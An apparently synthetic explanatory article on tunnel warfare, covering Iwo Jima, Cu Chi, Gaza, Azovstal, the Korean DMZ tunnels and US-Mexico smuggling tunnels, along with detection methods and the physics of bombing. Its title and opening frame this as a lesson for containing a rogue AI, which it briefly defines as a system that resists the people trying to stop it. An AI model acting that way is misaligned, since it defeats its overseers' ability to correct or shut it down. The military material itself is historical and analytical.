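# Underground Tunnel Networks Under Military Assault, from Tora Bora to Gaza, and What They Suggest About Besieging a Rogue AI

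## Underground strongholds and what keeps them going

Underground warfare is fighting from, inside or for possession of caves, tunnels and bunkers. In the seventh and eighth centuries, monks in Anatolia, now part of Turkey, hid from Arab raiders in underground cities, and medieval besiegers dug tunnels beneath castle walls to bring them down. In modern underground warfare, a weaker force fights, moves, stores weapons or commands its troops from a tunnel network (connected or neighbouring passages and rooms below ground) while a stronger enemy holds the surface. Some networks have held out for days, others for months or years. *Subterranean Operations* (ATP 3-21.51, 2019), the manual U.S. Army brigades use to plan such fighting, puts the number of known underground facilities worldwide at more than 10,000.

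This record is also relevant to AI safety. A rogue AI is a system that pursues its own aims against the people responsible for it and resists their attempts to stop it. If one ran on computers inside a hardened site, destroying the site might be impossible or impractical, and the authorities might have to isolate it instead.

The battles that matter most here run from 1945 to 2026:

- On the Pacific islands of Iwo Jima (February to March 1945) and Okinawa (April to June 1945), Japanese garrisons fought American landing forces from caves and tunnels.
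- At Cu Chi, northwest of Saigon, Viet Cong guerrillas used tunnels against American and South Vietnamese forces from the mid-1960s. Most of these tunnels dated back to the years of French rule.
- At Tora Bora, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, al-Qaeda fighters faced Afghan militias, American special forces and American bombers in December 2001.
- At Azovstal, a steelworks in the Ukrainian port of Mariupol, Ukrainian troops held out against Russian forces in the spring of 2022.
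- In Gaza, Israel went to war with Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ran the territory, after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. A ceasefire followed in October 2025.
- In Iran, American and Israeli aircraft attacked the country's underground missile bases in 2026.

### Why a weaker force digs

Earth stops shell fragments and enough rock stops bombs. *Subterranean Warfare* (Heilig, 2000) traces how armies without air power came to rely on this protection. In the Korean War the Chinese, short of heavy weapons, first dug simple tunnels between fighting positions and eventually built complexes inside the mountains, with rooms for sleeping and eating and some passages wide enough for small trucks to carry supplies to the troops on the forward slope. Heilig, then a U.S. Army major, concluded that air power has had little or no effect on underground structures. That is too sweeping as a judgement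 on the battles, because the Japanese garrisons in the Pacific survived the bombardments but still lost the islands once American infantry came in after them.

Cover gives the defender time. The U.S. Army describes the aim of digging similarly, as preserving a force, prolonging the conflict and wearing down an opponent who would win a quick fight in the open.

Digging also hides people. *Fighting in the Unknown* (Meier, 2021) recounts how eight thousand American and Australian troops entered a heavily bombed area of Vietnam in January 1966 and found rice and deserted fortifications but no Viet Cong, who had gone underground. Drones have since made the surface more dangerous. *Subterranean Operations* (Andrews, 2025), a study for the U.S. Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, cites the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijani drones spotted Armenian trenches and guns on a line that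 had stood since 1994. *Use of Subterranean Infrastructure in Contemporary Conflicts* (Boyer, 2025) found that Ukrainian defenders of Bakhmut used basements as command posts and shelters, which made their positions harder for Russian artillery to identify.

A connected network also lets fighters move unseen. They can leave a building that is about to fall, or come up behind troops who have already passed. John Spencer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes battles over single neighbourhoods in northern Gaza that lasted a week because Hamas fighters slipped in and out of tunnels and avoided a decisive engagement. In his account, the tunnels gave Hamas the initiative in most of the fighting. But defenders underground have poor communications, few exits and a constant need for air.

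### The parts of a complex

The U.S. Army calls the entrances to a tunnel network portals. Some are vertical or sloping shafts from the surface, and others open horizontally into a hillside. Defenders hide them under netting or vegetation, or inside houses. If defenders lose the use of every entrance, they can no longer fight on the surface, bring in supplies or leave.

A well-built site has a blast door behind its entrance to keep the pressure of an explosion out of the passages. If the door fails, the walls confine the blast and channel it inward, where it can rupture lungs and eardrums at a distance that would be safe in the open. Attackers who botch an attempt to break open one of the largest doors can jam it permanently. Doors further in divide the tunnel into compartments. The Modern War Institute reports that after Israel bombed Gaza's tunnels in 2021, Hamas's leaders authorized $225,000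 for more of these doors, so that a bomb would collapse less of the tunnel beyond the point it struck.

Galleries are the passages that link the entrances to the rooms. Builders give them sharp turns, which weaken a blast and deny attackers a long line of fire. A cave-in can crush people or cut them off from air, exits and help, and digging them out is slow because a cubic yard of soil may weigh 2,700 pounds. The rooms hold beds, stores, hospitals, workshops or command posts, and planners usually put the most important rooms deepest. A garrison that loses its storerooms may still be safe from bombs, but it has only the food and ammunition within reach.

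Air is the most urgent need. Normal air contains 21 percent oxygen. According to the U.S. Army, people may start panting at 17 percent and develop headaches and dizziness at 15; below 9 percent they lose consciousness and may die. Breathing adds carbon dioxide, which settles in unventilated spaces and at 10 to 15 percent suffocates people within minutes. Gunfire and generators add carbon monoxide. A garrison therefore spoils its air faster when fighting than when resting, and has less time once the fans stop or the vents close. Even trained troops misjudge the danger. In March 2025 about 100 Russian soldiers moved through about 15 kilometres of disused gas pipeline to get behind Ukrainian lines in Russia's Kursk region, and Boyer cites leaked videos that indicate oxygen starvation and methane poisoning among them.

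People underground need drinking water, and without a supply or a store they weaken within days. They also need drains and pumps to keep groundwater and sewage out of the passages. If these fail, rooms flood and trapped waste spreads infection.

Electricity runs the lights, fans, pumps and telephones, so these tend to fail when the power does. Without lights the tunnels are completely dark, and ordinary night-vision goggles are useless because they need faint light to amplify. Communications are fragile even when the power is on, because radio carries badly through earth and defenders depend on wires, fibre-optic cables, couriers or antennas at the surface. If those fail, the people below may remain alive and well supplied but receive no orders or warnings, and an underground headquarters can no longer command forces outside.

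Most purpose-built underground facilities rely on outside connections, which the U.S. Army calls umbilicals. An attacker can therefore stop a buried site from working by cutting its entrances, power, air or communications instead of crushing it, a method called functional defeat. But many large sites keep generators, stored water and air filters inside and can run for long periods without outside supplies. Wrecking the ventilation also leaves bad air for any soldiers the attacker later has to send in.

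### Caves, tunnels and purpose-built bunkers

American military doctrine sorts underground sites into three categories, the first of which covers both natural caves and hand-dug tunnels. These are rudimentary if they have no shoring (the timber, brick or concrete that holds up a roof) and sophisticated if they have shoring and some basic amenities, such as lights, drains and air shafts. A rudimentary cave or tunnel may still be strong if the rock around it is solid. Defenders can adapt a cave quickly, but a tunnel takes longer. The Modern War Institute reports that Hamas needed about a year and $275,000 for each kilometre of standard tunnel.

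The second category is the basements, car parks, subways, sewers and aqueducts that a city already has below street level. Nobody designed these to survive bombardment, but their depth or concrete may be enough to protect them.

The third kind is the purpose-built military facility, which counts as deep if it has more than 20 metres of earth or rock overhead and as shallow otherwise. Builders of shallow ones often dig a pit, put up a concrete structure and cover it over, while deep ones require mining. *Hard and Deeply Buried Targets*, a 2005 National Academies survey of such sites for the U.S. government, reports that many underground command complexes and missile tunnels lay 100 to 400 metres down, and a few reached 700. One representative missile tunnel had two entrances, blast doors a metre thick and 120 metres of rock and soil above its working area. The National Academies concluded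 that the United States could not count on destroying the working areas of some of the most important sites, even with the nuclear weapons it then had.

The types that protect their occupants better also depend on more supplies and equipment. A man in a shallow cave may need little more than food, water and an open entrance. A command centre under a mountain needs cooling, filtered air and a lot of electricity, so it has more equipment that can break, although its builders will have provided spares.

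Real sites straddle the categories. Azovstal was a working factory with Cold War shelters underneath. Gaza fits the categories worst. In 2019 the U.S. Army thought non-state armed groups had little capacity to build facilities of the third kind, and counted Hamas among those that repurposed simpler ones. By 2025 Andrews was placing Hamas's deeper tunnels in the third category, and suggested that the doctrine should also account for a network's size, which in Gaza is hundreds of miles. That seems right, because an attacker can seal a single tunnel in an afternoon but not a thousand connected ones, though their walls and depth may be the same.

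### The attacker's five choices

Under U.S. Army doctrine, troops who come upon an underground site should generally stay out of it, limit the harm it can do them and continue with their original mission. The Army gives commanders five ways to do this and ranks them by the time and soldiers they require, but it doesn't give figures for either.

Attackers can bypass an entrance by going around it, or straight over it if nobody is using it. This requires the fewest troops, although a wide detour can take time and the fighters left behind may emerge later among the supply trucks. Attackers can also neutralize a site, which means making it useless to its defenders for a while, usually with artillery or air strikes and sometimes by burying the entrance. The defenders may replace their casualties and use the site again, so troops have to watch it at least until the whole force has passed.

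Controlling an entrance takes more manpower, because a unit must hold a position where it can stop anyone from using it. The control lasts only as long as the unit stays, and each additional entrance ties down more soldiers.

In the doctrine, containing a site means sealing it, though in ordinary usage the word also covers guarding the exits to keep defenders inside. Troops defeat the surface defences, search for every opening and air shaft, and hold a ring around the site while engineers collapse the tunnels, pile up earth or weld steel across the doors. An invented operation in the manual gives a sense of scale. A brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, meets one underground munitions store on its way to another objective. Two infantry battalions and a cavalry squadron form the outer ring, and a third battalion storms the defences. Engineers fill the air shafts with earth and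 blow in the smaller entrance. Neither earth nor explosives will close the larger entrance, so mechanics weld it shut, and a fresh battalion flies in to keep watch.

Clearing, which means entering the complex and removing its defenders, weapons and traps, takes more resources than any other choice. The attacker needs an outer and an inner ring of troops on the surface, a separate force to fight below, and specialists with breaching tools, robots, dogs and air monitors. Reinforcements going in and wounded coming out may have to share a single passage. Commanders can limit the job, for instance by ordering troops to stop at the first junction, but a unit that decides to clear can rarely keep to its original timetable.

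Sealing works only if the attacker has found every opening, and the U.S. Army tells commanders to assume that finding them all may be impossible. In Gaza, where many shafts open inside buildings, Andrews judged that units could quickly bog down trying to guard or destroy entrances. Israeli forces, who were also searching for hostages, still concentrated on the two most demanding options, containing and clearing.

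A siege, which the list does not include as a separate choice, combines encirclement with cutting off supplies and lasts until the defenders surrender, break out or die. The attacker accepts a longer operation in exchange for fewer fights underground.

### Holding time

Such operations can be compared by holding time, the number of days from the start of an assault or encirclement to the end of organized resistance. This number depends heavily on which starting event is used.

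Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and its forces had encircled Mariupol by early March (Michigan Public, 2022); the BBC's *Mariupol* dates the blockade from 2 March. On 21 April President Vladimir Putin ordered his army to besiege the city's Azovstal steelworks rather than storm it, according to *Key moments in the battle for Mariupol*. Ukraine announced the first surrenders on 17 May, and the rest of the garrison surrendered over the next four days, according to The Star's *Battle summary* (2023). Fandom's *Battle of Azovstal* dates the end of the battle to 20 May.

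| Starting event | Date in 2022 | Days to 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Russia invades Ukraine | 24 February | 85 |
| Blockade of Mariupol begins | 2 March | 79 |
| Putin orders a siege of the steelworks | 21 April | 29 |

Andrews says the defenders held out for almost three months, which fits either of the first two dates. The BBC gives two months inside the works, which fits none of the three and implies a start around the middle of March. The count of 79 days from 2 March is the useful one for studying hunger, because the blockade of the city began that day. The 29 days are a better measure of how long the steelworks held as a fortress, since until late April Ukrainian troops were also defending other parts of Mariupol. Comparing the 79 days with a figure from Iwo Jima, which is counted from an infantry landing, would mean comparing a blockade with an assault.

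## How hidden tunnels are found and mapped

Attackers have to find a tunnel network before they can bomb, guard, seal or clear it. The hollow itself is hard to detect because the signal at the surface is usually weak, even though air differs sharply from soil or rock. The National Center for Physical Acoustics' *Seismic Tunnel Detection* explains that tunnels are small compared with the detail instruments can resolve, often have irregular outlines, and lie in uneven ground that produces many false signals. Searchers therefore also look for the noise, heat and rubbish that diggers make, and for people who know where the tunnels are.

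### Vibration

Seismic sensors measure ground movement, and acoustic sensors measure sound. Operators can leave an array of them in place to listen for digging, hauling or footsteps, and locate the source from small differences in when the signal reaches each sensor. They can also strike the ground and look for waves that a void has scattered or delayed. Passive listening works only while someone below is making noise, so it cannot detect a finished tunnel where fighters are sitting still. In a dense city, operators also have to distinguish digging from traffic, pumps and shelling.

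Andrews's study for the U.S. Army found that Israel's seismic and acoustic sensors were less effective in Gaza's sandy soil than in Lebanon, where the tunnels run through rock. Loose grains rub together as a wave passes and turn its energy into heat. The high frequencies, which would locate a small tunnel most precisely, fade first. Solid rock carries vibration much farther, and digging through it takes drills or explosives, which are loud.

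Soldiers searching by eye can find tunnels more easily in sand than in solid rock, because a tunnel in sand collapses unless the builders line it, while one in rock may need no lining. Israeli troops who come across prefabricated concrete panels take them as a sign that an entrance may be near.

### Radar

Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the earth and records the echoes that return where the ground's electrical properties change, such as at a tunnel roof. The delay of each echo gives the depth. Somebody has to move the antenna across the ground above the tunnel, and a trained analyst has to tell a void from a pipe or a layer of stone.

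Low frequencies reach deeper but blur small objects, and wet clay or salty ground can absorb the pulses within a few metres. This is a problem around San Diego, where the clay-like soil is good for digging. KPBS, the city's public broadcaster, has reported tunnels there more than 90 feet (27 metres) down, and says surface clutter and electromagnetic interference also distort the instruments' readings. Experts cited in The Media Line's *Why Are 60% of Gaza's Tunnels Intact, and Can Israel Destroy Them?* say the difficulty in Gaza is the mixture of materials in the ground.

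### Gravity

A void has less mass than the earth that diggers took out of it, so gravity directly above is very slightly weaker. For a long horizontal tunnel the reduction is

Δg = 2πGΔρR²/z

where G is the gravitational constant (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²), Δρ is the difference in density between the soil and the air, R is the tunnel's radius and z is the depth of its centre. With a radius of 1 metre, soil of 2,000 kg/m³ and a depth of 10 metres, Δg comes to about 8 × 10⁻⁸ m/s². Geophysicists measure such changes in microgals, each of which is 10⁻⁸ m/s², so the answer is about 8 microgals, or less than one part in 100 million of the Earth's pull. A portable field instrument has noise of several microgals. At 20 metres the signal halves to about 4 microgals. It also spreads over a strip twice as wide, which makes it easier to confuse with an ordinary change in the soil.

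Many real tunnels are narrower than the one in this example, and the reduction in gravity is proportional to the square of the radius. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that a smuggling tunnel at Otay Mesa, in San Diego, which American agents announced in 2025, was 42 inches high, 28 inches wide and about 50 feet (15 metres) down at its deepest. A circular tunnel of equal area at that depth in the same soil would reduce gravity at the surface by only 1.3 microgals.

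Better instruments exist, such as cold-atom gravimeters, which measure how fast a cloud of chilled atoms falls. *Underground operation at best sensitivity of the mobile LNE-SYRTE Cold Atom Gravimeter* (Farah, Guerlin and colleagues, 2014) reported a sensitivity of 1 microgal after 100 seconds. The team was working in an underground laboratory that scientists use because it is so quiet, and a battlefield is noisier.

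A gravity gradiometer removes some of the noise by comparing gravity at two heights, so that a tremor which shakes both measurements equally cancels out. But the gradient falls with the square of the depth. *Can Traditional Terrestrial Applications of Gravity Gradiometry Rely Upon Quantum Technologies?* (2021) cites a claimed resolution of 20 eötvös (the unit of gravity gradient, 10⁻⁹ per second squared) after ten minutes of averaging. The tunnel in the worked example produces about 8 eötvös at 10 metres, and would have to lie within about 6.5 metres of the instrument to reach 20. The method is also slow, since taking a ten-minute reading every 5 metres means a kilometre takes 33 hours.

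*Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (2025) reports that a Chinese team has since detected underground structures with a gradiometer mounted on a vehicle. That could make surveys less laborious, but the crew still has to drive over the ground it is surveying, and in a war the enemy may hold that ground.

### Heat, photographs and searching on foot

Thermal cameras, which can work from the air, measure surface temperature. Israeli forces have found them most useful for tunnels that are newly dug or being ventilated, because disturbed earth and moving air differ in temperature from their surroundings. Several metres of soil obscure the heat of the passage itself, so a deep, finished tunnel with its vents inside a building is hard to detect this way.

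Analysts also compare satellite and aerial photographs to find disturbed earth, new construction and disguised ventilation shafts. Diggers have to put the soil somewhere, and a kilometre of passage 2 metres high and 1 metre wide produces 2,000 cubic metres of it. But photographs don't show shafts that open inside kitchens, as many in Gaza do.

That leaves soldiers to search the buildings and the ground themselves, under fire and among booby traps. Guy Aviad, a military historian who studies Hamas, told The Media Line that Israeli troops found thousands of shafts during the war, far more than Israel had estimated. Israel had watched Gaza from the air for years, so its low estimate suggests that searching from a distance misses many shafts. Aviad added that nobody can reach every shaft without controlling all of the territory, and the full extent of the network remains unknown.

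### Drilling and smoke

A borehole shows definitively whether there is a tunnel at one spot. To be sure of hitting a 2-metre-wide tunnel that crosses a 100-metre line at an unknown point, a crew needs about 50 holes, all deep enough and none drifting off the vertical. Crews therefore drill after another method has narrowed the search. An old borehole can still be useful because vibration, air and water from a tunnel may reach the surface through it.

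After troops find a tunnel and secure its entrance, they send in coloured smoke and watch where it comes out to trace the tunnel's connections. The smoke can reveal vents and other entrances nearby, but closed blast doors stop it. It also cannot reveal a separate tunnel nearby, which limits its use in Gaza, where many tunnels are not physically connected. Troops also look for solar panels and sources of water and electricity, and they lower cameras down the shaft before engineers, dogs or robots go in to map the inside.

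### Prisoners, informants and software

Israeli interrogators question captured fighters about the tunnels' entrances and routes and how Hamas uses them, and intelligence officers recruit sources inside Gaza. A person can describe a tunnel that is too deep or too quiet for any sensor to detect, and explain what it is for. But a fighter may lie, know only the stretch he used, or be unable to match a route he remembers from underground to a map of the surface.

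Software can combine these partial clues. The Israeli military uses machine learning to scan large numbers of images for signs of digging, to merge seismic, radar and thermal readings, and to predict routes from terrain and past finds. American border officials use a simpler version, a threat map based on earlier discoveries, soil and geography. The weakness of such predictions is that they send searchers back to the kinds of places where they have already found tunnels. Andrews considers the software especially valuable in Gaza because there are so many tunnels, but does not say how many tunnels it found.

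### The tunnels under the Korean demilitarized zone

Between 1974 and 1990, South Korean and American searchers found four tunnels under the demilitarized zone that has separated North and South Korea since 1953. South Korea regards the tunnels as invasion routes. The measurements of the first two come from Korean War Educator, a history website, and those of the fourth come from Lavin and Rogers's *North Korean Infiltration Tunnels and Clandestine Tunnel #4*.

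| Tunnel | Discovery | Depth | Height and width |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 November 1974 | 0.45 m | 1.2 × 0.9 m |
| Second | 19 March 1975 | 50 to 160 m | 2 × 2 m |
| Third | 17 October 1978 | 73 m | slightly smaller than the second |
| Fourth | 24 December 1989 | 145 m | 1.6 × 2.6 m |

A South Korean patrol found the first tunnel without instruments, after seeing steam rise from the ground and hearing explosions below, according to a U.S. Army history of the search. South Korea then hired a mineral company to drill for others near Cholwon, where intelligence reports pointed to more digging, but the company's 69 boreholes found nothing. An American team that specialized in precise drilling for water wells took over in March 1975. After twelve days of round-the-clock work, one of its drills broke into a void 155 feet (47 metres) down. People on the surface had heard drilling from below,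 according to the Southeast Missourian.

The Army history gives the second tunnel as only 4 feet by 3, but repeats an estimate that 30,000 troops an hour could have passed through it. That is more than eight people a second, which is impossible where soldiers have to crouch in single file. The 2-metre measurement is more believable, though the troop estimate still seems high.

According to NK Econ Watch's *DPRK tunnnels under the DMZ* (2006), a North Korean defector who had helped build the third tunnel told the South about it. Kim Se-kon, a geologist with the American drilling team, recalled that the tunnel was still hard to pinpoint because the defector knew the area from the northern side. Then, on 10 June 1978, an explosion disturbed an abandoned borehole. Kim attributed it to a faulty dynamite charge from years earlier, while the Southeast Missourian describes a blast by the diggers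 that sent water gushing out of the hole. Searchers dug towards the spot and broke through four months later.

North Korea denied responsibility for this tunnel, then claimed to have dug it for coal. The National Interest's *FACT* points out that the surrounding rock is granite, where nobody would expect to find coal.

The fourth tunnel is the best evidence that instruments can find tunnels. Geologists mapped the granite and the faults that cut through the ridge, and geophysicists used seismographs to search along the faults at depths of 100 to 500 feet. Boreholes confirmed the find, and in March 1990 the allies broke in through a tunnel of their own. Lavin and Rogers estimate that the North Koreans blasted about 4 metres a day over 2.5 to 3 kilometres. At that rate the work took around two years, so there were many explosions for seismographs to detect.

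Choe (2012) reported in the New York Times that nobody had found another tunnel since 1990, despite thousands of drilling operations by the South Korean military and private enthusiasts. Common estimates are that 16 to 20 remain hidden. These estimates are based on photographs, defectors' accounts and the sound of explosions, according to The National Interest's *North Korea's Most Lethal Weapon Isn't Nuclear Weapons (It's Underground Tunnels)*, so they are better read as a count of leads than of confirmed tunnels. The failure to find more does not disprove the estimates either, since a passage 2 metres wide and hundreds of metres down was almost impossible to detect, according to a South Korean defence paper of 1990.

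### Smuggling tunnels under the US-Mexico border

The American border with Mexico offers a much larger sample. Smugglers there dig mostly to move drugs, but Fisher (2026) reports in *'Our border is closed'* that they are also turning to tunnels to move migrants as surface crossings become harder.

The official counts of cross-border tunnels cover different periods and areas. *CBP's Strategy to Address Illicit Cross Border Tunnels* (2012), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, put the total since 1990 at more than 140. The Government Accountability Office's *Border Security* (2017) counted 67 discoveries in fiscal years 2011 to 2016, all but five of them in the Border Patrol's Tucson and San Diego sectors. The Cato Institute obtained records of another 40 from 2017 to 2021. By July 2026 the total for the whole border had passed 230, according to Libertad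 Digital's *Así burlan los cárteles el muro de Trump* (2026).

The Justice Department counted 99 cross-border tunnels since 1993 in the Southern District of California alone and classed 28 of them as sophisticated, according to Daily Sabah's *Authorities uncover US-Mexico tunnel tied to $45M cocaine operation*. In September 2026 American officers found the hundredth tunnel on the 16-kilometre stretch between San Diego and Tijuana, Зеркало.az's *США обнаружили сотый подземный туннель наркокартелей на границе с Мексикой* (2026) reports. The longest on record ran for 4,309 feet (1,313 metres), according to *Longest cross-border tunnel discovered in San Diego*, a 2020 announcement by the Drug Enforcement Administration and its partners.

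How agents find a tunnel depends on its type. They find shallow, crude tunnels on patrol when the ground caves in, and tunnels that join storm drains or sewers by walking the pipes. They find long, deep tunnels mainly through investigations. DEA's *San Diego Tunnel Task Force uncovers sophisticated cross-border drug tunnel* describes a case in which agents learned of a smuggling group, located the entrance with Mexican help and obtained a warrant for a warehouse in Otay Mesa, where they found the exit.

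Tunnel-detection instruments performed poorly at first. In 2004 officials followed a radar reading to a dirt road in Calexico, California, drilled 20-foot holes and found a water shaft. Nearly a year later they found a real tunnel close by, using radar, a camera robot, a sniffer dog and human intelligence, according to The Herald's *Technology not best way to find illegal tunnels*. According to the 2012 audit, the border agency still had no technology that could detect tunnels routinely and accurately.

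The agency now has permanent underground sensors meant to locate where a tunnel crosses the border and project its path to the entrance and exit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump adminstration cracking down on cartel tunnels at southwest border*. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* for 2026 shows that they cover little ground, with the first 6 miles formally entering service in April 2025. In 2022 officials had cut the eventual goal from 99 miles to 36, citing intelligence and data on tunnelling. A contract for the remaining 30 miles followed in January 2026, and Congress has provided $250 million. Officials told the GAO that year-long trials had shown the sensors could meet their requirements.

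### Whether people find more tunnels than instruments do

A DHS project manager said in 2009 that every known tunnel under the border had been found by accident or through human intelligence, and none through technology. That was a slight overstatement, given the Calexico case, but agents still described their work in similar terms in 2017, when CBS News reported that leads from informants and neighbours were the most trusted method, with seismic, acoustic and radar equipment in support.

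The claim that human sources have found more tunnels than instruments have is probably true of the US-Mexico border. The difference is hard to quantify because federal counts sort tunnels by type and place and don't record how agents found them. Accidental discoveries, such as a patrol car dropping into a sinkhole, also inflate the human total, even though they involve no tip. The claim fits Korea less well, since the search for only one of the four tunnels there began with a named human source, and that search also needed a lucky explosion.

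The comparison has also been unfair because nearly all of the border had no sensors. Formal testing on the newly equipped stretches was due to begin in late fiscal year 2026. If smugglers keep digging there and agents still hear about the tunnels from informants first, a lack of sensors will no longer explain it.

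## Why bombing and shelling seldom destroy a tunnel network

Even after an attacker finds a tunnel, a bomb must send enough force through the ground to collapse it. Most of the energy from a surface burst goes into the air, and the shock that enters the ground fades quickly with distance. A network's length also protects it, because an attacker who can wreck any one point may have thousands of others left to hit.

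### How the ground weakens an explosion

An explosion above ground sends the vast majority of its energy into the air, according to *Experimental and Numerical Investigation of the Ground Shock Coupling Factor* (Shelton, Ehrgott and colleagues, 2014). Burying the charge deeper strengthens the shock in the soil, up to a depth beyond which further burial adds nothing. Engineers express the loss as a coupling factor, the ground shock from a charge at or near the surface divided by the shock from the same charge fully buried. For a charge resting on the ground, *Ground Shock from Penetrating Conventional Weapons* (Drake and Little) recommends a factor of 0.14, or about a seventh.

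Drake and Little, two U.S. Army engineers, drew on more than a hundred test explosions in soil. They fitted the results to an equation for the peak pressure P at a distance R from a charge of weight W:

P = 160 f ρc (R/W^(1/3))^(−n)

Here f is the coupling factor, ρc is the soil's density times the speed of waves through it, and n describes how fast the shock fades. The 160 applies when P is in pounds per square inch, R in feet and W in pounds. The table applies the equation to 1,000 pounds (454 kg) of explosive, using the engineers' suggested values for each soil. For comparison, ordinary air pressure is about 100 kilopascals (kPa).

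| Soil | Buried charge 50 ft (15 m) away | Buried charge 100 ft (30 m) away | Surface charge 100 ft (30 m) away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose dry sand | 110 kPa | 13 kPa | 2 kPa |
| Dense sand | 870 kPa | 150 kPa | 21 kPa |
| Saturated clay | 15,000 kPa | 5,200 kPa | 730 kPa |

Loose sand gives good protection because a bomb's shock uses up its energy crushing the air spaces between the grains. The soil that hides Gaza's tunnels from Israel's sensors also helps to shield them in this way. Waterlogged clay has almost no air to crush, so a bomb's effect carries much farther through it.

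These figures are better for comparing cases than for predicting damage. Shelton and colleagues set off seven identical charges at positions from 76 centimetres below the surface of dry sand to 30 centimetres above it, and found that the standard coupling factors did not accurately describe the shocks. They concluded that pressure and ground movement need separate factors, which depend on more than the depth of the charge.

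Deeper tunnels require much larger charges because two charges produce the same peak pressure only when R/W^(1/3), the distance divided by the cube root of the explosive's weight, is the same for both. Under this rule, called cube-root scaling, the weight of explosive needed grows with the cube of the distance. The same effect takes about eight times the charge at twice the depth and a thousand times the charge at ten times the depth.

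Many important sites are deep underground. *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (National Research Council, 2005) puts most of the command complexes and missile tunnels it surveys less than 250 metres down. If a one-ton charge could just wreck a room 20 metres away, wrecking the same room from 200 metres away would take roughly 1,000 tons.

Bombs that burrow before they explode lose less energy to the air, so they work much better against shallow bunkers than bombs that explode on the surface. The National Research Council judged that American weapons could threaten many of the bunkers protected by the equivalent of less than 3 metres of concrete. B-52 bombers also collapsed stretches of the Viet Cong's earth tunnels at Cu Chi. Burrowing helps much less against a deep site. If a bomb penetrated 20 metres of rock above a room 200 metres down, it would still be 180 metres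 away and would need only about a quarter less explosive to destroy the room. *Bedrock Prime* (Dudas, 2012), a U.S. Navy officer's thesis, notes that many weapons would shatter on the hardest rock and that the few able to survive the impact reach only limited depths.

The defender can also respond by digging deeper. James Tegnelia, then director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, said "it's a lot easier to dig a tunnel 50 feet deeper" than to develop a weapon that can defeat 60 feet of granite. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brace for a Big, Big Boom*, his agency planned to test a 700-ton charge in a Nevada tunnel, the largest conventional explosion it could imagine using against deep tunnels. By cube-root scaling, the same effect at twice the distance would take 5,600 tons.

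### The arithmetic of a long network

A bomb that collapses a tunnel destroys only the section near the blast. Gaza's network is often said to be 560 kilometres long. If each direct hit destroyed 20 metres, destroying the whole network would take 28,000 direct hits.

Attackers rarely know exactly where a tunnel runs, so they would need more bombs than this. If a bomb has to land within 5 metres of the tunnel's centre line, and the attacker knows the route only to within 50 metres on either side, about one bomb in ten will hit. The total then rises to 280,000, even if the attacker has mapped all 560 kilometres that closely.

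An attacker might reasonably settle for cutting the network into pieces. One cut every 500 metres would take only 1,120 hits and would make it much harder for fighters to move underground. But people in each piece could keep fighting if they had their own shaft, and they could dig around the cuts. At the pace and cost the Modern War Institute reported for Hamas, 20 metres of new tunnel takes about a week and costs $5,500.

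At a large purpose-built site, the attacker struggles to find the room that matters. Sepp (2000), in *Deeply Buried Facilities*, a study for the U.S. Air War College, considers a site where the attacker has found the entrance but the entry tunnel is 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres) long. The facility could lie anywhere within about 4,600 acres (19 square kilometres), or half that if the tunnel doesn't double back. The long tunnel also protects against a bomb at its mouth, because the blast should die out over a length 500 times the tunnel's diameter, which is 8,000 feet for a tunnel 16 feet wide.

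The National Research Council breaks the destruction of a buried target into six steps. The attacker has to find and identify the target, get a weapon to it, and make the weapon penetrate and explode. Enough energy then has to enter the ground, the shock has to reach the facility, and the facility has to be weak enough to fail. If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the attack would succeed only 53 percent of the time.

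### The bombardment of Iwo Jima

American bombers attacked Iwo Jima for months before Marines landed there on 19 February 1945. *Summary*, a chapter of the Marine Corps' official history of the war, says the raids denied the Japanese unrestricted use of their two airfields but also did much to drive the garrison underground. Rear Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the ships that carried out the final bombardment, reported in the United States Fleet's *Amphibious Operations* (1945) that high-altitude bombing and long-range shelling had done negligible damage. Photographs showed substantially more defences in early February than in December, despite the raids.

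The Marines' corps headquarters recommended nine days of naval bombardment before the landing, and one of its divisions asked for at least ten, but the Navy allowed three.

Bad weather disrupted the shelling on the first day, 16 February, because the ships fired only when aircraft could see where the shells fell. On the second day the ships had to make way for minesweepers and for swimmers checking the beaches. Japanese gunners hit all twelve gunboats supporting the swimmers off the eastern beaches. By evening the Americans had located heavy batteries overlooking those beaches, including three guns missing from their maps, but they estimated that most of the major known defences were still undamaged.

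The bombardment was much more effective on the third day, when the ships came within 1,800 to 3,000 yards (1.6 to 2.7 kilometres) of the shore and fired almost continuously from 7 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. They destroyed or heavily damaged the main positions on and behind the landing beaches. Blandy attributed the improvement both to the shorter range and to practice, since the crews and pilots had by then learned what the real targets looked like.

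The Marines' own artillery had similar trouble once it was ashore. The 75 mm and 105 mm howitzers were too light for the strongest positions, and the heavier 155 mm guns and howitzers sometimes needed up to a dozen hits on the same place to cause major damage. On 6 March eleven artillery battalions fired about 22,500 rounds in one of the heaviest barrages of the battle, but it had no decisive effect, according to the Marine Corps history. Over the whole battle, artillery ashore fired about 450,000 rounds on an island of eight square miles, or one for every 46 square metres.

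### Whether a longer bombardment would have helped

Marines and naval officers were still arguing about the three-day bombardment more than 25 years later. Most Marines who fought on the island believed that a longer one would have shortened the battle and saved many lives. They pointed to the pillboxes and covered gun positions around and between the southern and central airfields, many of which were on fairly open ground where ships could have hit them directly at short range. The bombardment left these positions virtually untouched, and the Marines took eight days and suffered heavy casualties capturing them. Major General Harry Schmidt, who commanded the landing force, thought naval guns could have achieved much there with more time.

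The Navy's first answer was that the operation had to fit between the invasions of Luzon and Okinawa, the ships were far from their supply base, and nobody had yet proved in service that they could take on heavy ammunition at sea. Its second answer, given in a naval account quoted in the Marine Corps history, was that even thirty days of bombardment would have had little more effect, because bombs and shells could not reach into the caves and tunnels. According to that account, only infantry with explosives could have cleared or sealed them.

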